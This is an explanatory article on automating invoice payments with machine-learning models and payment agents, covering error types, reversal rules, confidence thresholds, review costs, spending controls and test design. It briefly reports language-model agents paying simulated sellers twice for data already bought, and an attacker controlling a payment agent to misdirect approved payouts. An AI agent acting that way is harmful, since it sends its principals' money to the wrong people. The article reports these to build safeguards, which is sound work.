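# Automating payments and other financial decisions with machine learning: error rates, human review and validation

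## How a machine-learning model comes to decide a payment

Companies and banks have let computers make payments for decades. With a standing order that sends a landlord $2,000 on the first of each month, a person sets the payee, amount and date in advance, and the computer then makes each payment without further approval. An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning model is fitted to past examples and produces estimates, such as that a figure is probably the invoice total, a transfer is probably fraudulent, or an account will probably hold $3,200 on Friday. An automated payment is one that a system makes based on such an estimate, without a person approving that payment. Banks use the term straight-through processing for the wider arrangement where a document or payment goes from receipt to execution with no human review.

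A hypothetical firm pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, worth $5 million in total and $500 on average. Its clerks type in each invoice, compare it with the order and approve the payment. The firm wants a model to do most of this.

### One invoice from arrival to settlement

A supplier of cardboard boxes emails a firm an invoice for $500, due in 30 days. The firm already holds related data, such as the supplier's bank details, the purchase order and the list of paid invoices. Even before a model runs, the scan may be blurred, the supplier may send the invoice twice, the bank details on file may be out of date, or a fraudster may send a convincing copy with a different account number. Someone who notices any of these problems at this stage can correct it with an email or a phone call.

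The model then turns the page into data. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives a picture of the page and a list of fields, and returns a value for each. A single error in a critical field (payee, account number, amount or currency) makes the payment wrong. The model may read a 5 as an S, or mistake the subtotal for the total, so the OCBC system checks the values against rules. For example, an IBAN, the international format for account numbers, contains check digits that almost always reveal a misread character, and net plus tax should equal gross. These checks catch misreadings, but not a fraudulent invoice whose account number is valid and correctly read but belongs to the fraudster. At this stage, an error is still only a wrong entry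 in a database, which a clerk can overwrite.

Ordinary code then turns the model's output into a decision. The rule might be to pay on the due date if the system is at least 99% confident of the invoice data, the supplier is on file, the amount matches the order and the invoice number is new, and otherwise to send the invoice to a clerk. Rules can also cause errors. If a rule compares invoice numbers character by character, the system will treat "INV-1041" and "1041" as two invoices and pay both. It will repeat this error whenever the same situation arises, whereas a model may misread only the occasional page. The firm can still cancel payments waiting in the queue.

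On the due date, the accounting system instructs the bank to pay the supplier. If the connection drops and the system resends the instruction without checking whether the first one got through, the bank may pay twice even though every field was correct. The time the firm has to recall an instruction depends on the type of payment. A bank that collects payments into batches may be able to remove one before the batch is sent, while an instant payment goes through in seconds.

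A firm can cancel a payment until settlement, when the money moves from its bank to the payee's bank. After that, the firm has to recover the money from someone else's account.

### Reading, predicting and acting

A document-reading system processed the box supplier's invoice. This kind of system's errors are comparatively easy to find, because the right answer is on the page and a second reader can check it in a minute.

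When a system predicts from account records, there is no document to check the prediction against. A bank's fraud screen, for example, uses the amount, the payee and the customer's history to estimate how likely a transfer is to be fraudulent, and a rule holds transfers that score above a set level. A savings service forecasts next week's balance and moves the surplus out of the current account. That forecast can be checked only later, when the rent falls due and the account does or doesn't hold enough to pay it. Sometimes a prediction can never be checked, because a bank that blocks a transfer may not learn whether it was honest.

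A payment agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out the steps of a payment itself. Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, written for the law firm Fenwick, distinguish agents from "autopay" for recurring bills because an agent makes decisions in pursuit of a goal the user has set. This adds a way to fail, since an agent can have all the data right and still take the wrong step.

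*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents choose the payment workflow but do not write out the card data. The agents pass a request such as "Complete my payment" down a hierarchy until one of them starts the matching workflow. When the workflow needs a card number, it pauses to ask the user, validates the number's check digit, and stores the number in a fixed variable from which later steps fetch it. The model therefore cannot garble the number when passing it on, but it can still start the wrong workflow or none at all. In tests with simulated payment functions, the success rate on the checkout task ranged from 3.2% to 100%, depending on the language model.

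Any of these systems can either decide payments or advise on them. The model decides if the payment goes out without anyone having to act. A system that pays at five o'clock unless someone objects is therefore automated, even if many people have the chance to object. If a clerk must approve the payment before money leaves, the model only advises, for example by filling in the invoice data.

### Six ways for a payment to be wrong

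The US Automated Clearing House (ACH) network carries payroll, bills and supplier payments in batches. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows a sender to reverse a payment only for certain errors. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists a duplicate payment, a wrong account, a wrong amount and a wrong date. This list is a useful starting point for classifying payment errors, but two other kinds are not on it.

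| Error | Example at the firm | Permitted reason for an ACH reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The box supplier's $500 goes to another supplier with a similar name | Yes |
| Wrong amount | The model misses a decimal point and the firm pays $50,000 for an invoice of $500.00 | Yes |
| Duplicate | The firm pays both the emailed invoice and the posted copy | Yes |
| Wrong time | The model reads the due date 04/05 as 5 April when it means 4 May, and the firm pays a month early | Only if a credit went out late or a debit came early, so not here |
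| Payment wrongly made | The firm pays a forged invoice for boxes that nobody ordered | No |
| Payment wrongly held | The rule stops a genuine invoice because the supplier has changed banks, and the supplier suspends deliveries | There is nothing to reverse |

The forged invoice is not on the list because the rules define errors by what the sender intended. Nacha's *ACH Risk Management 2023* (2023) reproduces the definition, under which an entry is erroneous if it goes to a different receiver, or for a different amount, than the sender intended. The firm intended to pay that amount to that account, but it wrongly believed it owed the money. A high score for reading accuracy is therefore no evidence that a system avoids this mistake, since the model may have read the forged invoice perfectly.

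Wrongly held payments lead to late fees, lost discounts and lost goodwill, but they are easy to leave out of an error count because no money goes to the wrong place. A count that omits them would show no errors for a system that held every invoice.

### How far each type of payment can be reversed

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. The merchant draws the money through the card network, and if the cardholder disputes the charge, the cardholder's bank can claim the money back from the merchant's bank. This procedure, called a chargeback, usually has a deadline of about four months and covers duplicate charges and wrong amounts as well as goods that never arrive.

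With a direct debit, too, the payee draws the money, and the payer's bank can return the debit. A consumer in the euro area has eight weeks to reclaim an ordinary direct debit without giving a reason, while a US business generally has about two banking days to return an ACH debit it did not authorise.

The firm's supplier payments, however, are credits that it sends itself, and the rules protect senders less. An ACH reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement, as Nacha explains in its answers on the rule. If a firm checks its accounts only at the end of a month with 21 banking days, about three quarters of the payments will already be too old to reverse. Even a prompt reversal may fail, because the receiving bank has no obligation to process it and may return it for insufficient funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). In The Clearing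 House's *Payments Pulse* (2021), one bank asked about a customer that had sent duplicate credits by mistake and tried to reverse one, but the reversal was returned because the money was gone. The Clearing House, which runs payment networks for US banks, replied that the customer could try again within the same five days.

Instant payments leave even less room to correct a mistake. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, settles payments one by one and around the clock under the Federal Reserve Board's rule (2022). Payments over FedNow and its private rival RTP are final. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?* warns customers that nobody can guarantee recovery. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Operating Procedures* (2023) provide separate messages for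 requesting a return and making it, so the request alone does not return the money. Banks have a better chance to act before the payment is complete. The rule lets them take extra time over a payment if they suspect the funds came from fraud, as PYMNTS reported in *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*, though this also delays some honest payments.

On-chain payments move tokens on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank runs. Many use stablecoins, tokens whose issuers peg them to a currency such as the dollar. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no operator can reverse it, so a refund has to come from the recipient. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, which stops a thief from spending them but does not by itself repay anyone. Klungness and colleagues note that US consumer protections for electronic transfers so far do not cover crypto payment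 systems, and that developers can write spending limits into the code. These limits, along with checks before sending, have to provide the protection that chargebacks give card payments.

### Error rates and confidence scores

Suppose the firm's model gets 99% of payments right. On 10,000 invoices a month, it would make 100 wrong payments, or about five every working day. At the average amount, these add up to $50,000. The loss could be much smaller, because many suppliers will return a duplicate payment when asked, or much larger, because the single missed decimal point in the table overpays by $49,500.

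Vendors and researchers often report accuracy per field, and an invoice has several critical fields, so a model with 99% accuracy can misread more than 1% of invoices. If the model reads each of four fields correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right on 96.1% of invoices (0.99⁴), and about 394 payments a month go wrong. If the errors always occur together on the same bad scans, 100 payments go wrong.

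The firm can use confidence scores to decide how much to trust each output. A confidence score is a number that the system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. The score can be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of outputs with that score that are correct. For example, about 990 of 1,000 outputs scored 0.99 should be correct. If only 950 are, the system is overconfident, and there will be 50 errors instead of the ten the firm expected.

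A case that scores at or above the threshold goes through without review. If the firm sets the threshold at 0.99 and 7,000 of the 10,000 invoices reach it, coverage, the share of cases processed without review, is 70%. If 14 of those 7,000 are wrong, the accepted-case error rate (called selective risk in the research literature) is 0.2%. The other 86 errors are among the 3,000 invoices that go to the clerks, who may or may not catch them. Overall accuracy is still 99%, but the firm now pays 14 wrong invoices without review instead of 100. A higher threshold would normally reduce that number further but send more invoices to the clerks.

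All of this depends on scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and a language model's own statement of confidence does this poorly. In tests on three public collections of business documents, Jin and colleagues measured how many fields a system could accept while keeping errors among them to 10% or less. Using the models' own confidence signals, the system could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields. Using a score that also drew on the page layout, the legibility of the text and the validity checks, it could accept 49% to 72%. A 10% error rate would be far too high for paying suppliers, so the result is better evidence that a good score helps than of how many fields a firm could safely accept.

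These numbers change after the model is released. Drift is a change in the incoming data, or in how the data relate to the right answer, that alters a model's error rate. Suppose the suppliers who send 1,000 of the firm's monthly invoices adopt a new layout, and the model's error rate on those invoices rises from 1% to 6%. The monthly total then rises from 100 wrong payments to 150, even though the model itself is the same.

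### How much firms automate today

Financial firms in the United Kingdom use AI widely but seldom let it move money alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 firms on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The same share used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Firms could evidently report more than one type. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or executing trades.

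Those figures cover only agents. A fraud screen that holds transfers by a fixed rule makes decisions without being an agent, so automated decisions are probably more common than the 9% suggests. The regulators' previous survey, in 2024, came closer to measuring them. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 55% of AI use cases in that survey involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The two figures of 2% don't show that autonomy stayed level between the surveys, because the earlier one is a share of use cases and the later one a share of firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the participating firms. It mentions several pilots of agentic payments among the applications to the FCA's testing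 programmes.

Adoption worldwide is similar, but more of it is experimental. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance covers 628 respondents, including 352 financial firms. Of these firms, 79% were at least piloting process automation, 57% fraud detection and 52% agentic AI. More than half of the firms with agentic AI were still running pilots.

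IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reported a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software. In the survey, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Only 19% monitored their models for drift in real time, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits.

These surveys provide less information about invoices because they cover financial firms, not the accounts departments of other organizations. Jin and colleagues write that in most financial institutions, the largest part of the cost of processing a document still comes from having a person check the extracted fields. They cite no survey for this, but they work at a bank that has this problem.

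## Deciding which payments to automate and capping what an error can cost

The accepted-case error rate in the earlier example would be 0.2% whether the 14 wrong payments the firm made without review were for $50 each or $50,000 each. To decide which payments to automate, the firm has to weigh the chance of an error, the loss it would cause and the cost of having a clerk check the payment.

### When a review is worth its cost

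Let q be the probability that the model's output is correct, L the loss if the firm pays on a wrong output, and c the cost of a review. Paying without review loses (1 − q)L on average. For a $500 invoice with q = 0.99, where an error would lose the whole amount, the average loss is $5. A clerk who never makes a mistake and costs $4 per review would therefore save the firm an average of $1 per invoice.

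Clerks do make mistakes, however. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper with no data of its own, assumes that an error remains after review with a fixed probability r. A review then costs c + rL on average, and it is cheaper than paying at once when

c + rL < (1 − q)L, or q < 1 − r − c/L.

With c = $4, L = $500 and r = 0.5%, review saves money when q is below 0.987. If the right-hand side is zero or less, review never saves money. This applies to any invoice of $4 or less, since the check would cost at least as much as the error.

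In this formula r is the same for every payment, however likely the model was to be right. A clerk who compares the model's output with the page can only correct an error if there is one. Suppose instead that the clerk catches a share d of the model's errors and leaves correct outputs alone. The chance of an error after review is then (1 − d)(1 − q), and review pays when

c + (1 − d)(1 − q)L < (1 − q)L, or q < 1 − c/(dL).

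Take c = $4 and d = 0.7, a catch rate that a real firm would have to measure.

| Loss from an error (L) | Review pays if q is below | Chance of an error at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.886 | about 1 in 9 |
| $500 | 0.989 | about 1 in 88 |
| $5,000 | 0.9989 | 1 in 875 |
| $50,000 | 0.99989 | 1 in 8,750 |

One confidence threshold for all payments is therefore wrong. With a threshold of 0.99, the firm would review a $50 invoice scored 0.95, spending $4 to save $1.75 on average. It would also pay a $50,000 invoice scored 0.995 without review, although spending $4 on one would save $175 on average.

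The two formulas lead to different decisions about large payments that the model has probably got right. In Lonkar's version the threshold can never exceed 1 − r, so with r = 0.5% the firm should not review a payment with q = 0.996, whatever the amount. In the other version, review is worth its cost for any payment that is large enough. They differ because only Lonkar's version allows for clerks spoiling correct payments, for example by mistyping an account number. If a clerk spoils one correct output in 1,000, reviewing a $50,000 invoice with q = 0.9995 prevents $17.50 of expected loss and adds about $50. Lonkar therefore wants firms to report how often reviewers change correct outputs, as well as how often they accept wrong ones. A firm can reduce the problem by having clerks send a doubtful invoice back instead of retyping it.

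Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive a similar limit in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Handing a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. They tested this with a model that uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Their formula put the break-even reviewer accuracy at 93%, and in their experiment it fell between 90% and 95%.

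A firm may also have too few clerks to review every payment worth reviewing. Yu and colleagues prove that the reviewer should take the cases with the largest expected saving, which for the firm is d(1 − q)L − c. A $50,000 invoice with q = 0.999 has an expected saving of $31, while a $50 invoice with q = 0.80 has one of $3. Clerks who started with the lowest scores would check the $50 invoice first.

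### Estimating the loss and the probability

The loss from an error, L, often differs from the invoice amount. If a regular supplier returns a duplicate payment when asked, L is close to zero. If the payee is a fraudster, L is probably the full amount. A wrongly held payment has its own L, such as a late fee or a missed delivery.

Yu and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs review when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" needs it only when that chance is above 33%. A firm can likewise set one threshold for releasing payments and another for holding them.

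The firm usually has to calculate L from the amount that the model read. If that amount is wrong, the error may still be caught. If the model misses the decimal point and reads $500.00 as $50,000, L is higher and the invoice goes to a clerk. If it reads $50,000 as $500, the invoice may go through, but the firm then pays too little, and the supplier has a strong reason to report the shortfall.

The probability is harder to get right, because the formulas require the true q and the firm has only a confidence score. The method comes from early research on machines that read print, and the difficulty is just as old. Chow (1957) treated character recognition, on documents such as cheques, as a decision whose errors have costs, and allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting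 and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) summarises the rule, under which the machine rejects whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection.

The payment rule with a perfect reviewer (d = 1) is Chow's rule with a threshold of 1 − c/L. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejecting, and so the threshold, varies from case to case. A firm whose invoices range from $50 to $50,000 needs such a version.

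*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exact, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case when they contain estimation errors. Using a more elaborate estimate of the error probability can raise costs. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors from six groups of signals. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but its costs were higher, at 0.567 per day against 0.416 for Chow's rule. One of the thresholds, which were set from the costs, was a 1% chance of error, and the second model had only 1,195 past cases from which to learn such small probabilities.

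To automate a $50,000 invoice, the firm would have to recognise outputs that are wrong only once in 8,750 times. It handles just 10,000 invoices a month of all sizes, so it can't realistically tell whether a score of 0.99989 is more reliable than one of 0.999. Reviewing all of its largest payments is the practical choice.

### Where expected loss is a poor guide

The average loss from an error doesn't show whether a firm could absorb the loss when it happens. A 1 in 100,000 chance of sending $2 million to the wrong account costs $20 on average, and so does a 4% chance of losing $500. The firm could lose $500 many times and carry on, but losing $2 million might leave it unable to pay its staff.

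The formulas also treat each payment separately, but errors often occur together. For example, the faulty rule for comparing invoice numbers could cause dozens of invoices to be paid twice on the same day. Fraudsters can also keep changing a forged invoice until it resembles those that get paid, so a q measured on past invoices will be too high for these forgeries.

Sometimes the loss falls mostly on the customer. If a savings service moves $300 too much out of a customer's account, the company may lose only a $30 refund, but the customer may be unable to pay the rent. A company that counts only its own $30 will conclude that it should automate the transfer without review. It should include the customer's loss in L, although measuring that loss in dollars still treats $300 as equally serious for everyone.

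A firm can deal with such cases by setting a maximum error rate that applies however much money automation would save. Lonkar proposes limits of this kind for errors in amounts, account identifiers and other critical fields. The firm then looks for the lowest-cost threshold that stays within the limits and leaves its clerks no more cases than they can review. If no threshold meets both conditions, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. Lonkar adds that the firm must not loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

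### Controls that limit the loss

The firm can also reduce L directly by placing checks in ordinary code between the model and the bank. These checks apply regardless of the model's confidence score.

**Caps on amounts.** The simplest control is a maximum for each payment and for each day. Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, built both into a system through which software agents buy data. Before each payment, the code refuses any request that exceeds 10 units or would take the day's total above 100. In simulated runs, total spending fell from $550 to $400, while blocked requests rose from 40 to 70. The test was small and included deliberate overspending, so it shows that the caps work as written but not how much a real firm would save. A cap does not stop wrong payments below it, so a daily cap of $100,000 still permits losses of up to $100,000 a day until someone notices. A cap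 that is too low delays genuine payments.

A limit on the number of payments can reduce losses more than a limit on their total. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, describe an agent that has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an original recipient and a replacement for each payout, but allows at most one to switch. The payer then decides to switch the 12-unit payout, but the payment system cannot yet verify this decision. An attacker who controls the agent can send the 12 units to the original recipient and the other three payouts to replacements. All 24 units then go to the wrong people, although every payment has an approved payee, the right amount and a valid signature.

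A cap on the total sent to replacements doesn't prevent this, because the cap must be at least 12 to permit the largest switch, and the three small payouts also add up to 12. If the system instead allows only one replacement payment, the attacker can misdirect at most 16 units. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, with amounts adapted from simulated bank data, Zheng and colleagues found that limiting the number of replacement payments reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17%. When all the payments in a batch are equal, the two limits perform the same.

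**Approved payees.** The code can refuse any account that is not on a list of known suppliers. This stops a forged invoice with an unknown account number, if the code takes the account from the list and not from the invoice. It does not stop a payment to the wrong supplier on the list, a wrong amount or a duplicate. A fraudster who persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details on the list will also receive that supplier's later payments. A firm can protect the list by phoning the supplier on a number it already holds to confirm any change, and by having one person enter the change and another approve it.

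**Payee-name verification.** Many banks, including those in the UK and the EU, can check before a payment whether the account belongs to the named payee. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies with a match, a close match or no match. The check catches many mistyped account numbers and changed bank details. It misses a fraudster who has opened an account in a similar business name, and it does not show whether the firm owes the money.

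Accounts departments match each invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received, and pay only if the supplier, quantities and prices agree. This catches forged invoices for goods nobody ordered. It also catches duplicate invoices if the system marks orders as paid. Matching doesn't catch mistakes in the order itself or check the bank account to be paid. It also can't help with bills that have no purchase order, as is often the case for rent, electricity and legal fees.

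Matching also requires comparing the right figures. In an example from Lonkar, a customer deducts 500 rupees from an invoice of 24,780 and pays 24,280. Comparing the invoice total with the net payment would wrongly suggest an error, because the total corresponds to the amount before the deduction. Lonkar also warns that a failed arithmetic check may mean the supplier added up wrongly, and that figures can agree by coincidence.

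**Request keys.** A request key stops the firm from paying twice when a connection fails and the system resends an instruction. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment processor uses these keys. The customer's system attaches a unique key to each request, and Stripe stores the result of the first request with that key. If a later request has the same key and the same details, Stripe returns the stored result without repeating the operation. If the details differ, it returns an error.

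The protection can lapse after 24 hours. Stripe may then delete the key and would treat a later request with that key as new, so a system that fails on Friday evening and retries on Monday could pay twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells customers to retry only within the first 24 hours, and after that to find out what happened to the original request.

Request keys also miss duplicates that are not retries. If a supplier sends an invoice by email and by post, the firm's system may create two payments with different keys. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested language-model agents on simulated sellers that requested a second payment for data the agents had already bought. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 of these encounters. To catch such duplicates, the code has to identify the debt as well as the request. Uddin and colleagues' system does this by refusing a new key for a payment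 reference that it has already settled. The firm could use the supplier and invoice number as the reference, after standardising invoice numbers so that "INV-1041" and "1041" match.

**Delaying settlement** gives the firm time to catch a bad payment. The box supplier's invoice is due in 30 days, so the firm gains little by paying it today. In the meantime, a second copy may arrive or the supplier may report that its email account has been hacked. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the possible loss falls to zero if all four payouts can wait until the system has verified the payer's decision. If only some can wait, only the others remain at risk. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check, and too long a delay makes payments late.

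Someone must be able to halt all automated payments at once, including those already in the queue. Lonkar's required controls include a "kill switch" for critical incidents and a way to return to the last approved version of the model and its rules. The firm handles about 476 invoices per working day, so an error that goes unnoticed for two days may affect hundreds of them. The switch can't recover money that has already settled, and it also delays genuine payments while it is on.

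The code should also stop individual payments automatically. Lonkar recommends sending a document to review if the system times out, the currency is unknown or a validity check fails. Yu and colleagues use a similar default. When a case differs too much from the training data, their system assumes at least a 50% chance of error, whatever the model's confidence. At ten other river sites, this rule sent every case to review. It was the cheapest policy at eight of them, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and were unlimited in number. A firm that adopts such a default needs enough clerks to review the extra invoices when a large supplier changes its invoice layout.

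### When a fixed rule is enough

Some payments don't need a model. A standing order can pay the rent. A subscription that varies by a few dollars needs only a rule that pays one bill a month from a known supplier, up to a fixed amount. Some suppliers send invoices as structured data files, so ordinary code can copy the account number and amount without reading an image.

A fixed rule does the same thing every time, so a programmer can test it on the boundary cases and know what it will do. Its errors come when circumstances change and nobody updates it. A standing order for rent will keep paying the old amount after the landlord raises it, or after the firm has moved out.

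A model is useful when people can't write down all the cases in advance. The firm's suppliers use hundreds of different invoice layouts, and one supplier may write "ctn dbl wall 40x30" for an item listed on the purchase order as "double-wall carton, 40 by 30 cm". A model can often match the two descriptions. It can also forecast the balance of an account with irregular income, or find combinations of amount, time and payee that suggest fraud.

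The firm should compare a model with the best simple rule, not with having clerks check everything. At $4 each, checking all 10,000 invoices costs $40,000 a month. If 1,000 of them are recurring bills that a fixed rule can pay, the rule saves $4,000 a month without a model. Complicated rules can do worse than simple ones, though. Yu and colleagues tested two hand-written scoring schemes for choosing which days to review. The schemes sent 55% and 75% of days to the reviewer and cost 0.814 and 1.244 per day. Adjusting the model's cut-off to reflect the cost of each error, with no review at all, cost 0.596 per day.

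Most systems use a model to interpret the document or request and fixed code to move the money, as in the card-payment system by Chua and colleagues. In their tests, the two language models with the lowest success rates mostly failed because the request stopped at one of the top two levels of the system's hierarchy and never reached the right workflow. For a firm, such a failure would usually mean a late payment, which is cheaper to correct than money sent to the wrong account.

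### Sorting the firm's 10,000 invoices

Suppose the firm's invoices fall into the five groups below, and an error loses the whole amount of the invoice. As before, a review costs $4 and catches 70% of errors.

| Group | Invoices | Total value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring bills of a known amount | 1,000 | $400,000 | Automatic, by fixed rule |
| Up to $1,000, known supplier, matches the order | 7,700 | $1,540,000 | Automatic if the score reaches the threshold for that amount, otherwise reviewed |
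| $1,000 to $10,000, known supplier | 1,000 | $2,000,000 | Reviewed for now |
| Over $10,000, known supplier | 40 | $800,000 | Never automatic |
| New supplier or changed bank details | 260 | $260,000 | Never automatic |

In the group of invoices up to $1,000, the threshold rises from 0.886 for a $50 invoice to 0.994 for a $1,000 one. Suppose 7,000 of these invoices, averaging $200, reach their thresholds each month. If 0.2% of them are wrong, the firm makes 14 wrong payments worth $2,800. Reviewing all 7,000 would cost $28,000 and prevent about $1,960 of that loss, so the firm should pay them without review.

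Invoices between $1,000 and $10,000 average $2,000, and the threshold for that amount is 0.997. With only 1,000 such invoices a month, the firm can't yet tell whether a score of 0.997 corresponds to three errors in 1,000. If the true error rate is ten in 1,000, each $4 review saves $14 on average. The clerks should therefore check these invoices until the firm has enough results to certify a threshold.

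The firm never automatically pays the last two groups, invoices over $10,000 and those with a new account number, whatever the model's score. A single error on an invoice over $10,000 could cost more than all the expected monthly losses from the small ones. The firm is most exposed to fraud when an account number is new, and reading the invoice accurately doesn't prevent that fraud. A clerk therefore calls the supplier on a phone number already on file or, for a new supplier, one found independently of the invoice. A second person then approves the payment.

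To enforce these decisions, the code caps each payment that relies on the model at $1,000 and the daily total of these payments at $100,000. The 7,000 payments total an average of about $67,000 per working day, so the daily cap leaves some room for busy days. The firm would then automate 8,000 of its 10,000 invoices, but these account for only $1.8 million of the $5 million it pays out.

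## Measuring the error rate before release

The plan to pay 8,000 invoices a month automatically depends on an error rate of 0.2% among the 7,000 that rely on the model, a figure the firm has so far only assumed. To measure it, the firm has to run the model on invoices for which it already knows the right answers. Bank supervisors expect banks to run such tests, but any firm that lets a model pay its bills needs them.

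### Fields, documents, payments and dollars

Suppose each invoice has five critical fields: payee, account number, amount, currency and due date. If the model reads each field with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all five right on only 95.1% of invoices (0.99⁵) and makes at least one error on about 490 of the firm's 10,000.

The number of wrong payments can differ from the number of misread invoices. Suppose the validity rules stop 300 of the 490 misread invoices, the firm also pays second copies of ten invoices that the model read correctly, and each wrong payment misdirects $100 on average. We can then calculate four error rates for the same month.

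| Unit | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Field | A wrong value in a critical field | 500 of 50,000, or 1.0% |
| Document | An invoice with at least one wrong critical field | 490 of 10,000, or 4.9% |
| Payment | A payment that goes out wrong | 200 of 9,700, or 2.1% |
| Dollar | A dollar that goes to the wrong place | $20,000 of $4.85 million, or 0.4% |

Developers can use the field rate to see what to fix, but only the last two rates include the duplicates. Those two can differ widely. If the 14 wrong payments a month were $50 each, they would make up 0.014% of the firm's $5 million, but at $50,000 each they would make up 14%. The firm needs both rates, and a separate one for wrongly held payments, which the table omits.

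Character accuracy, another common measure, is even less informative. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit still gives 99.95% accuracy, whether the digit is in the amount or in the supplier's slogan. Lonkar scores whole values instead. Amounts must match exactly, although "1.250,00" and "1250.00" can count as equal if the firm has declared the number format in advance. A value that the system omits, invents or takes from the wrong row counts as an error.

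Failed runs count as errors too. If the system times out on 200 of 10,000 invoices and reads 99% of the rest correctly, it has handled about 97% of all 10,000 correctly.

### Why a high average can hide a bad field

A firm comparing two versions of a model may want a single score for each, such as a weighted average of the field accuracies. Lonkar proves that one version can have the higher average and still be worse on a critical field. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the account number has weight w. Version A always gets the account number wrong, so it would send every payment to the wrong account. It reads every other field perfectly, so it scores 1 − w. Version B reads every field with the same accuracy b, so it scores b, and A scores higher whenever b is below 1 − w. With five equal weights, A scores 80% and beats a version that reads each field correctly 79% of the time.

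An ordinary update can cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose the old version reads each of the five fields with 99% accuracy, and the new one reads four of them with 99.9% accuracy but account numbers with only 96%. Average accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.1%, but wrong account numbers increase from 100 to 400 a month. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct invoices also rises, from 95.1% to 95.6%.

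Lonkar's remedy, mentioned earlier, is a separate error limit for each critical field, which the firm sets before the test. A model that exceeds any limit fails, however good its average. The firm uses the average only to rank the models that pass.

### Building the test set

Splitting last year's invoices at random into training and test sets usually makes the model look better than it is. The box supplier sends the same layout every month, so some of its invoices would land in each set, and the model could score well by having learned that layout. Lonkar recommends keeping all invoices from one supplier or template in the same set. The firm should also test the model on invoices from a later period than the training data, because it will use the model on invoices that arrive after training.

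The firm should then report error rates for known and unseen suppliers separately. If the model misreads 0.5% of invoices from known suppliers and 5% from unseen ones, and unseen suppliers send 10% of invoices, the overall error rate is 0.95%. If their share doubles, the overall rate rises to 1.4%. Once the firm has adjusted the model using a supplier's invoices, that supplier no longer counts as unseen.

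A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A model with a true error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 test invoices. If the firm tests 20 such versions and their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make no errors. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real chance is probably lower, but the firm should still choose a version using one set of invoices and test it once on another.

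People label the test set, and their mistakes matter when the model makes few. Suppose the model misreads one account number in 1,000 and an annotator mistypes one in 500. On 3,000 invoices they will disagree about nine times, and about six of those will be the annotator's mistakes. Lonkar therefore wants two people to label each critical field independently, with an adjudication step to settle their disagreements. The firm should keep the original answers and record whether each disagreement came from a slip, an unclear scan, ambiguous instructions or an invoice that contradicted itself. If nobody can read a digit, annotators should label it "illegible" rather than guess.

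People disagree much more when the question requires judgement. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, measured how much private grant money to US universities had research as its stated purpose. Three people independently read 651 short grant descriptions. All three agreed on whether the purpose was research in 77% of cases, which accounted for 91% of the dollars. Some weeks later, one of them relabelled 150 of the descriptions as research, not research or unclear, without seeing the earlier labels, and chose the same label for only 75%.

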